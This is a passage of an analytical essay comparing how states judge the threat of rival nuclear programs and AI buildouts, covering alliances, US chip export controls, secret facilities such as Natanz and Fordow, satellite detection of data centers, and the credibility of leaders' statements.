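Results from China make the role of democracy harder to explain. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, a large survey experiment, found that the Chinese public was also reluctant to use force against democracies. China is not a democracy, so this reluctance cannot come entirely from solidarity among democracies. In another experiment, in Brazil and China, Chinese respondents did not clearly distinguish democracies from other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the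 United Nations had approved the use of force. In both countries, UN approval had a larger effect than whether the target was a democracy.

One explanation is that respondents infer more from the word "democracy" than the researchers intended. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue that people assume a country described as a democracy is mostly white, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack it. If so, some of the apparent trust between democracies is racial prejudice, and prior odds based on that trust would be systematically wrong. The same problem would arise with the words "ally" and "rival", from which people also infer many other things.

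*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. Participants felt more threatened when their side was militarily weaker and less threatened when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the experiments, the effect of one factor depended on the other. Shared identity also made participants more willing to cooperate on economic policy. Because both power and identity mattered, the findings support Wendt without refuting the neorealists.

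More recent experiments cast doubt on the finding about power. In 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, with a 10 percent chance of eventually using its weapons against them. Those told that their own country was much stronger saw the neighbor as more of a threat than those told that the two were about equal. An American version with 1,434 adults in 2024 had a similar result. Respondents leading the stronger country were more inclined than those leading the weaker one to think the neighbor had aggressive intentions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for a strike was also 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, but partly because their strike had a 90 percent chance of success, against 5 percent for the weaker country's.

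In Beijing, the stronger position had a larger effect on respondents who already believed that other countries often have aggressive intentions toward China. Power seems to have made people rely more on what they already thought. This is discouraging for AI because the two countries with the largest buildouts are powerful and already distrust each other.

Two American survey experiments varied whether a foreign state was an ally and whether it violated human rights. Respondents were more willing to support military action against violators, and this effect was no weaker when the violator was an ally. The experiments were not about nuclear weapons, but the result suggests that people do not overlook everything an ally does.

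No one appears to have published an equivalent experiment on foreign AI programs, though it would not be difficult to run. Researchers could describe one data center, with the same number of chips and the same customers, and tell different respondents that it was in China, the United Arab Emirates, France or Japan. The nuclear results suggest that the answers would differ by country, but it is hard to predict by how much. Respondents would first have to decide what the data center might be for, which leaves more room for their opinion of the builder to influence their answers.

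### Japan's plutonium

Japan is the clearest real-world case of a program that an alliance has made acceptable. It owns roughly 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, about a fifth of it in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities sent spent fuel for reprocessing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as the amount that makes a first bomb possible, so the plutonium in Japan alone would in principle be enough for about a thousand bombs.

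The United States did not accept this at first. In 1977 the Carter administration, which wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, objected to the opening of Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, then agreed to let it run within limits. A nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries took effect in 1988 and gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel for thirty years. Neither side ended the agreement in 2018, so it remained in force.

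The alliance with Japan reassured American officials, who did not expect Japan to attack their country and thought American protection gave Japan little reason to want a bomb. But Japan's nuclear program is also open, and the IAEA inspects it closely, so the inspections might have reassured them instead.

China's reaction helps separate these explanations. In 2015 Fu Cong, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations committee that Japan had enough plutonium for more than a thousand warheads. Beijing had access to the same IAEA findings as Washington but found them less reassuring. China also had political reasons to embarrass Japan, so the speech does not prove that Chinese leaders feared a Japanese bomb. But it does suggest that inspections reassure a friend more easily than an enemy, who may ask what will happen if the inspectors have to leave.

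The calm also depends on Japan's own policy, which may be changing. Levite and Dalton note that Japan is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country.

### South Korea, Taiwan and the patron's leverage

An alliance also gives the stronger partner a way to stop a program. South Korea began its nuclear weapons program in 1970, as the Nixon administration was preparing to withdraw some of the American troops there. To stop Seoul from buying a French reprocessing plant, American officials made it clear that the security relationship and financing for South Korea's power reactors might suffer, and they pressed France to drop the sale. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the plant early the next year, but the program lasted in some form until about 1981.

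Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor that could make plutonium, and it was also working on reprocessing. The United States pressed Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, and in 1976 Taiwan promised not to reprocess fuel. Some of the work continued or resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then had the reactor shut down. By that time the United States no longer recognized Taiwan diplomatically or had a defense treaty with it. Its leverage came from Taiwan's dependence on American arms and on American fuel for its power plants.

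In both cases the United States was alarmed by a friendly country's program, because a bomb there might provoke North Korea or China and encourage other countries to build their own. An alliance can therefore make a program less likely to threaten the patron directly without making the patron much more willing to accept it. For decades the United States allowed Japan to reprocess fuel but withheld general consent from South Korea, another treaty ally, which had once tried to build a bomb. The United States did not state its support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea until November 2025.

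Leverage works only if the patron is willing to use it. In the 1980s the United States gave large amounts of aid to Pakistan, which was enriching uranium at Kahuta and went on to build a bomb. Washington needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and it did not cut off most of the aid until 1990, after those forces had left.

Threatening to withdraw protection is also awkward because fear of losing it may have started the program. Levite and Dalton see this fear returning among American allies. Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and many South Korean politicians want their country to have nuclear latency. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law, though this change is far short of a uranium enrichment program. Researchers have struggled to show that American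 threats of abandonment generally make allies want nuclear weapons, partly because Washington tends to hold back when it expects that result. The record therefore contains few of the threats most likely to have that effect.

### Who may buy American chips

There is no opinion experiment for AI, but comparing U.S. export rules across countries gives a rough picture of where Washington sees danger. Most advanced AI systems use processors designed by American firms, chiefly Nvidia. The Commerce Department controls their export and can require a license for each sale.

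The department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing their use in military systems, including weapons development. A year later it tightened the limits and extended license requirements to more than forty other countries, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The main concern was that Chinese buyers might get chips through the added countries.

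The most systematic ranking of countries was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years for ordinary purchases, with larger amounts for approved companies or for governments that signed an agreement. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

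| Builder | Relationship with the United States | January 2025 framework | What had followed by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rival | Refusal | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips; newer chips still barred |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Security partners with Chinese ties | National cap | Licenses for one large firm in each country, with security conditions |
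| Britain, France, Germany | Treaty allies | No cap | Sales without a cap |
| Poland, the Baltic states | Treaty allies | National cap | Cap gone with the framework |
| Japan, South Korea | Treaty allies | No cap | Sales without a cap and new technology agreements |
| Taiwan | Security partner without a treaty | No cap | Sales without a cap |

Enmity explains the top of the table well. No other large AI power faced the restrictions that China did, and the United States applied them to Chinese buyers in general, whether hospitals or arms makers. It also put particular Chinese organizations on its Entity List, which means exporters need a license to supply them. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, an AI model developer, in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military. Such listings are meant to distinguish between builders within a rival country, which is impossible on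 the basis of enmity alone.

Alliance explains the rest less well. Of the 31 other members of NATO, 19 were outside the favored group, including Poland and the three Baltic states, which are among the allies most hostile to Russia and least likely to threaten the United States. The group did include Ireland, which is militarily neutral. American officials seem to have given more weight to whether a country could keep chips away from China, and to how much it already mattered to the chip industry, than to whether it was a loyal ally. Even an ally can therefore worry the United States because of who its customers are.

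The Gulf states are the clearest example. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove the equipment and sell the investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under assurances both governments had helped negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's relationship with China had changed, as had American interest in Gulf money, but the Emirates had not become a democracy or signed a defense treaty.

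This resembles the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, except that Washington then wanted its allies to stop building and now wants them to build with American technology and keep Chinese firms out. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. The United States pressed Japan and South Korea over plutonium, but it has not pressed either to give up a large data center. There is no treaty or widely held norm against the spread of advanced AI to more countries, so an alliance can remove almost all of the patron's objection to an AI buildout.

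The leverage may also be weaker. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while chips keep working after delivery, though newer ones surpass them within a few years. Access to a model on an American company's servers is easier to cut off. The United States also depends on its allies far more for chips than it did for uranium. A Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced processors, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington could not have closed the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment by itself, so it pressed the Netherlands and Japan, which restricted their exports to China in 2023.

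### How Beijing and the allies see it

China has publicly criticized American allies mostly for these restrictions and less for their own data centers. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Neither statement describes a Japanese or German buildout as a military threat.

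China may show little public alarm about allied buildouts because they are small next to the American one and it does not take them very seriously. It also wants to sell its own technology in many of these countries, above all in the Gulf, and public alarm would not help it do so. Or China may see the allies' data centers as part of the American buildout, since many of them contain American chips and American companies run some of them. In that case, an alliance adds to the rival's capability, as in Walt's theory, which counts the capabilities of coalitions rather than single states. We cannot tell from public statements which view Chinese leaders hold.

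Recent reports show how little the United States and China trust each other on AI. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) describes the American intelligence agencies' assessment of Chinese AI as "hysterical". That assessment called China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI and highlighted its talent, data and government support, most of which would be equally useful to a commercial program. In September 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported analysts' warnings that the race between the two could drive humanity "off a cliff". Some dangers of AI, such as people losing control of a system, do not depend on enmity. But Washington and Beijing interpret every other indicator in light of their distrust, so each assigns a higher prior probability to a threat from the other before examining any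 data centers.

Many of America's allies worry about depending on American chips, cloud services and models, which Washington could restrict. They seldom say that they fear an American attack. When the three-group framework appeared in January 2025, two members of the European Commission objected that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland also protested. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

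Several allies have responded by building more AI of their own. The European Union plans very large public-private computing centers, which it calls AI gigafactories, and South Korea has chosen domestic firms to develop "sovereign" AI models. These projects resemble nuclear hedging in that a country pays for an option it hopes not to need because it doubts its protector. South Korea's 1970 nuclear weapons program began with a similar doubt. Washington has reacted differently to the AI projects. Many of them run on Nvidia's chips, so an ally's effort to depend less on American models can mean more sales for an American company.

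### Fear, market share and trade talks

That last point raises an objection to using chip policy as evidence at all. The rules may follow American business interests, with talk of threats used to justify them. People's Daily Online makes a version of this case, accusing Washington of "threat inflation" that serves domestic industry and helps to secure lenient regulation at home and export controls abroad. It cites a report by Taylor Lorenz in *Wired* about Build American AI, a group with links to a political fund that major technology investors support. According to the report, marketing agencies offered social media personalities $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat.

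People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The campaign shows that some investors found it useful to spread fear of Chinese AI, but it began years after the first chip controls, so it cannot have caused them. Officials may also sincerely fear Chinese AI, even if a company profits from exaggerating the danger.

American policy offers better support for the objection. In April 2025 the United States required licenses for exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier rules for China. By August it had agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the United States. A government that thought these chips would help build a weapon against it would be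 unlikely to take a share of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a commercial reason for the sales in July 2025, saying that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

This reason also has a strategic side. If Chinese firms keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and may improve more slowly, and the United States can still threaten to cut off the supply. Beijing seems to have understood this, because in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. A country might therefore sell chips to a rival out of greed, out of confidence, or because it has a different theory of how to contain that rival.

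Commercial interest also fails to explain why the controls exist. Nvidia opposed them and recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 rule of April 2025. A policy designed only to sell chips would not have shut the leading chip company out of much of its second-largest market. American model developers may gain when Chinese competitors lack chips, and Anthropic has argued for strict controls. Because the industry has interests on both sides, an observer cannot predict policy from those interests alone.

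Trade bargaining also affects the rules. In late 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. This was part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. Trade disputes have affected agreements with allies too. In December 2025 Washington paused a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier, because of unrelated trade disputes and not because Britain had become more threatening.

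The objection would apply to the nuclear record too. In the 1970s some Europeans suspected that American opposition to reprocessing plants was partly meant to protect American sales of reactors and fuel. The suspicion was hard to dismiss, but Washington also risked its own sales by pressing allies that were buying American reactors not to reprocess. Measures that hurt the government or its own firms are stronger evidence of alarm than measures that benefit them. By that standard, the 2022 controls are fairly good evidence that the United States feared China's buildout, while the caps on Poland are weak evidence that it feared Poland. The H200 licenses are harder to interpret, because Washington may have become less afraid, or it may have been as afraid as before but wanted something else more.

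## Secrecy: undeclared nuclear plants and undisclosed training runs

A hidden nuclear plant can alarm even countries that are not enemies of the builder. Russia and China both traded with Iran and had often resisted sanctions against it, but in November 2009 they joined Western governments in censuring Iran over a plant it had failed to declare.

The plant was alarming partly because Iran had a duty to declare it. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to report their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. A country that wants only reactor fuel gains little by hiding an enrichment plant, because it can declare the plant and keep running it, as Japan and Brazil do. Hiding the plant is more useful to a country that wants a bomb, since inspectors at a declared plant might notice missing uranium. The duty to declare therefore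 makes secrecy rare among peaceful programs, so secrecy can have a high likelihood ratio as evidence of a weapons program.

### Natanz, 2002

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two sites under construction in Iran. Its spokesman described "top secret" nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak and said front companies were buying material and equipment for them (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012). According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003), he also claimed that Iran had passed Natanz off as an anti-desertification project.

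The group was right about the site but mistakenly said its purpose was to make reactor fuel. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) concluded from the buildings visible in commercial satellite images that Natanz was more likely a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. American intelligence agencies had apparently reached that view earlier. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis pieced together press reports that the agencies had studied the site for months and given its coordinates to the IAEA before the press conference. If so, the governments most worried about the plant knew about it before the public did.

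In December 2002, the day after CNN broadcast the images, a State Department spokesman said that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury" the facility, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). Iran postponed a visit by the head of the IAEA from October until the following February. When he came, he saw a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings installed, and a much larger plant being built to hold over 50,000 centrifuges. An American official told the Arms Control Association that IAEA officials were "taken aback" by how far the work had come (*IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

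Building Natanz in secret did not itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. The rules at the time did not require Iran to send the IAEA a plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The breaches listed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) concerned 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported. Iran had turned some of this uranium into metal, which bomb makers need but which none of Iran's existing or planned reactors needed as fuel. The metal was therefore more specific evidence of weapons work than the hidden building was.

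The first official response came in June 2003, when the IAEA's board expressed "concern" but did not declare a violation, as Kerr reported in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*. That October, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections.

### Fordow, 2009

Natanz also led Iran to accept a stricter rule. From February 2003, Iran had to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran stopped applying the rule in March 2007, but the IAEA maintained that Iran was still bound by it.

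On September 21, 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant and called it "inconsistent with a peaceful" program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Their agencies had already gathered detailed information about its design, and the IAEA found that this matched what its inspectors saw in October. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

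President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the Qom plant "perfectly legal", but Acton (2009) explained in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* why it was not, and the IAEA agreed. Iran's failure to follow the early-notice rule stood out because, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), it was the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not applying the rule.

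The date of the decision mattered too. Iran said it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007, after it stopped applying the rule. Several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, and satellite images showed construction resuming that year. If the governments were right, Iran had broken the rule while still accepting it.

Iran said it built Fordow because it had received threats of attack against Natanz and wanted a backup plant that would survive one. That fear was reasonable, since American aircraft bombed both plants in June 2025. But the fear explains why Iran built Fordow under a mountain better than it explains why Iran hid the plant from inspectors. A government that expects an attack might worry that information given to inspectors will reach the attacker, although a government planning a bomb could give the same excuse.

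Finding Fordow also made the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. A secret site can therefore raise suspicion both about its own purpose and about whether the owner's other declarations are complete.

### What AI developers keep to themselves

No treaty obliges a country to declare a training run. Developers decide what to announce, and they often have commercial reasons to say little. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Competitors could have used those details to copy the model or to work out what the next one would cost.

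It can be just as hard to tell who is behind a data center. Google negotiated for a site in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka LLC, whose name did not identify Google. Companies ordinarily use such fronts in American real estate to keep land prices down and competitors uninformed, so a front company is less suspicious there than it was at Natanz. Even after a site opens, it may be unclear who is using it, because the agreements under which AI developers rent computing power are often secret, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it tracks data centers.

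Firms also have finished models that outsiders cannot use, which they may still be testing or may find too expensive or too dangerous to sell. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Until that day, a rival judging OpenAI by its public products would have underestimated it. But the hidden capability was skill at mathematics, and the company revealed it voluntarily.

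Classified projects are normal for armed forces but less common among private firms. A military may classify an AI system that defends its own networks as readily as one that attacks a rival's. An observer can therefore infer from classification that a project matters to the military, but not whether it threatens anyone.

Even when much is secret, finding no evidence of a covert AI program should slightly weaken the suspicion that one exists, or leave it unchanged if the search could not have found anything. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a large military complex near Beijing hides a data center for developing AGI. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert program would conceal it. That is true, but a site with no such program would also show no evidence.

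### How much secrecy changes the odds

The odds formula shows how much the two kinds of secrecy differ as warning signs. The shares in the table are invented. Both cases start from prior odds of 1 to 5 (a probability of 16.7 percent), so they differ only in the signs.

| Observation | Share of threatening programs | Share of harmless programs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a threat afterward |
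|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared nuclear plant | 60% | 3% | 20 | 80% |
| No undeclared nuclear plant | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 7.6% |
| Undisclosed training runs | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 17.4% |
| No undisclosed training runs | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 9.1% |

An undeclared nuclear plant multiplies the odds of a threat by 20, from 1:5 to 4:1. Undisclosed training runs raise the probability of a threat by less than one percentage point. Better intelligence about threatening buildouts would hardly help. When 90 percent of harmless buildouts also have undisclosed runs, finding such runs can multiply the odds by at most 1.11, even if every threatening buildout has them.

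The nuclear ratio depends heavily on the 3 percent figure for peaceful programs that hid a plant. If the figure were 10 percent, the ratio would drop to 6 and the probability to 55 percent. The share does seem low, since the countries known to have built plants in secret all arguably had weapons programs. But scholars may have judged some of those programs to be military partly because they were secret, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

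On the numbers in the last row of the table, knowing that a buildout has no undisclosed runs would halve the odds that it is threatening. A rival would learn more from openness than it does from secrecy. But a rival can't easily confirm that a developer has disclosed every run, and it learns much less from merely failing to find a hidden one.

### Narrower kinds of secrecy

A more useful sign would be a kind of secrecy that commercial firms usually avoid, perhaps breaking a legal duty to disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of certain very capable models, so hiding one would set a firm apart from most of its competitors. But the law exempts systems used only for military purposes, including some that a rival government would most want to know about.

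Secrecy that costs the builder money is another possible warning sign. A company that spends billions of dollars on a data center normally wants lenders, shareholders and customers to know about it. A very large site with no apparent customer, investor or product would be harder to explain as a business. Suppose 30 percent of threatening buildouts included such a site and 3 percent of harmless ones did. The likelihood ratio would be 10, but a rival relying on this sign would miss 70 percent of the threatening buildouts. The harmless buildouts with such a site might include government computers for weather forecasting or defending military networks.

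Researchers suddenly going quiet can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret bomb project. Silence from one AI company would mean little, because leading firms already publish less than they used to. It would be more surprising if well-known researchers at several competing firms stopped publishing and speaking in public at about the same time. Competition gives each firm a reason to be discreet, but it does not explain why they would all go quiet together.

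A false statement to another government would be a stronger warning sign than silence, because a company that doesn't say what it is training may only be protecting a product. A government that denies having a military training run and is later found to have one has misled others about exactly what they wanted to know. But governments also lie about defensive projects, and without a disclosure agreement they seldom have to make statements that others could check.

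### What outsiders can see

A developer can hide what a data center is doing much more easily than it can hide the data center itself. Large AI sites use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Epoch AI finds them through news reports and permits, and by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. It estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then estimates the number of chips from that power and the types of chips the owner has been buying.

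Epoch AI calculated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha had a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But such estimates can be wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

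Its database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where many local governments post permits online. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn more about American data centers from public records than an American analyst can about Chinese ones.

Satellite images also help to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds inconsistencies between announcements and images for two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one built by xAI in Memphis. It also discusses a 2024 argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. The study accepts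 that images can't show the chips inside a building, but argues that they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

Size is the biggest factor in whether outsiders notice a site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that they can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They base this on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. The estimate comes from a single analysis of public information and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may do better, as they did at Natanz.

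Chip sales provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to Chinese owners or small firms, and Koopmanschap and Barten think only about a million may be truly unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for a very large project, but they could also be spread among thousands of small buyers, so missing chips are weak evidence of a secret project.

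Electricity use becomes harder to interpret as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only 10 megawatts after about five and a half years. This efficiency gain matters less for frontier models as long as developers keep using more compute for each new generation. Some new sites are designed to draw a gigawatt or more, which makes them very hard to miss.

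The people a secret AI project depends on can also reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data center depends on AI researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians. Job advertisements and supplier contracts can show that a project is growing, and people who work on it may tell others about it.

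Most of this evidence is about capability. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives three reasons why even a complete map of the world's AI chips would not give rivals all the information they need. The map might not show who controls the chips and would not show what they are computing, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. The shape of the buildings at Natanz helped analysts work out what the plant was for, because a centrifuge hall has few other uses, but the buildings of an AI data center don't indicate what it is being used for.

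### Surprise and the observability problem

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which requires each side to know how far the other has come. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that they probably will not. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work may be spread across many firms and sites. Spying could also make matters worse, because the target can't tell whether the spies want to assess its progress or steal its technology.

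Arnold describes how the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when China was preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or American agencies might miss a new model design that let China advance without more chips. Arnold's example of such a surprise is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

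Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives reasons to expect a rival to have more warning: China has capable spies, American AI companies have weak security, and AI has so far improved fairly steadily. An acceleration in which AI systems do most AI research might also take months or years, leaving time to notice it. A rival's intelligence agencies can know about a project that is secret from the public, as with Natanz and Fordow. Arnold agrees that American firms are easy to spy on but thinks Chinese ones are probably harder to penetrate, although they reveal a good deal by releasing open-weight models.

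More warning would not fully answer Arnold, because a rival also has to know when to worry. Delaney concedes that there may be no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify action. If a developer enlarged its training runs a little at a time, a rival could follow every step and still not know which one should alarm it.

The strategist Iskander Rehman makes a similar point about thresholds in a piece for the Modern War Institute. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw further evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence, and thinks people may take some time to agree that it has arrived.

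Rehman compares the shock over DeepSeek with the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both show how hard it can be to judge a rival's progress, but neither is a good example of secrecy. Soviet scientists announced in 1955 that they planned to launch a satellite. DeepSeek published a detailed report on the model underlying R1 in December 2024, a month before the panic. In both cases, outsiders had useful information and failed to appreciate it, so more disclosure would not necessarily have prevented the surprise.

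### Kreps and Brundage on the period before AGI

If rivals can see the hardware but not what it is for, they could remain uncertain for years. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in an essay in the same collection as Brundage's, considers this uncertainty the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before AGI, when no state knows how capable the others are or what they would do. She concludes that faster progress could be safer if it shortened this period and rivals could watch it happen. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react in a crisis.

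Brundage considers the speed of the race dangerous in itself. Companies under pressure to release models first have less time to make them safe. He writes that outside testers once had months with a new model but now often have only days or weeks. He also warns that a state might attack if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Rapid progress would leave that state less time to find out whether it was right.

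The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The case for shortening the wait is stronger if the wait is long. If Brundage is right about the date, there is only a short period of uncertainty left to cut, and much less time to prepare.

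Kreps supports her argument with the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises from 1945 to 1962. But the last and most dangerous of these, the Cuban missile crisis, is not a clear example. By the autumn of 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. The United States announced its lead, and the Soviet Union tried to make up for its weakness by secretly placing missiles in Cuba, which led to the crisis a year later. Clearer knowledge of the balance may therefore have helped to cause the crisis.

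Kreps's case also depends on the assumption that governments and competing firms can see enough test results, compute use and other signs to follow one another's progress. Competition may make firms less open, as it did when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. A faster race would then shorten the uncertain period, but rivals would be less able to see what was happening during it. For speed to reassure anyone, governments would probably have to require disclosures that firms have commercial reasons to avoid.

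## Leaders' statements: nuclear intent and claims of AI supremacy

Governments that cannot see what a rival is building can still study what its leaders say. Such statements are easy to collect, but leaders can easily use them to mislead. A leader who wants a bomb usually denies it, and one who has no bomb may hint at having one to frighten an enemy. Governments therefore have to consider whether a leader with different intentions or capabilities would have said the same thing.

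### When words carry information

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. A costly signal is one that a bluffer would be reluctant to send, so it helps distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones. In a 1997 article, James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can spend resources immediately, for instance by moving troops, or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to abandon.

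A statement that doesn't bind the leader who makes it can still be informative if it departs from what other leaders say. Nearly every government without nuclear weapons denies wanting them, whether or not this is true, so a denial is weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 95 percent of threatening programs and 99 percent of harmless ones come with a denial. If the prior odds of a threat are 1 to 5, a denial lowers its probability only from 16.7 to 16.1 percent. A refusal to deny wanting a bomb, or an open statement of wanting one, comes with the other 5 percent of threatening programs and 1 percent of harmless ones, so it raises the probability to 50 percent.

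Leaders also talk to voters, party members, soldiers and investors at home, and foreigners hear them too. Sometimes a leader needs two audiences to believe different things. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had banned weapons. The denial was essentially true, but the US government dismissed it. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

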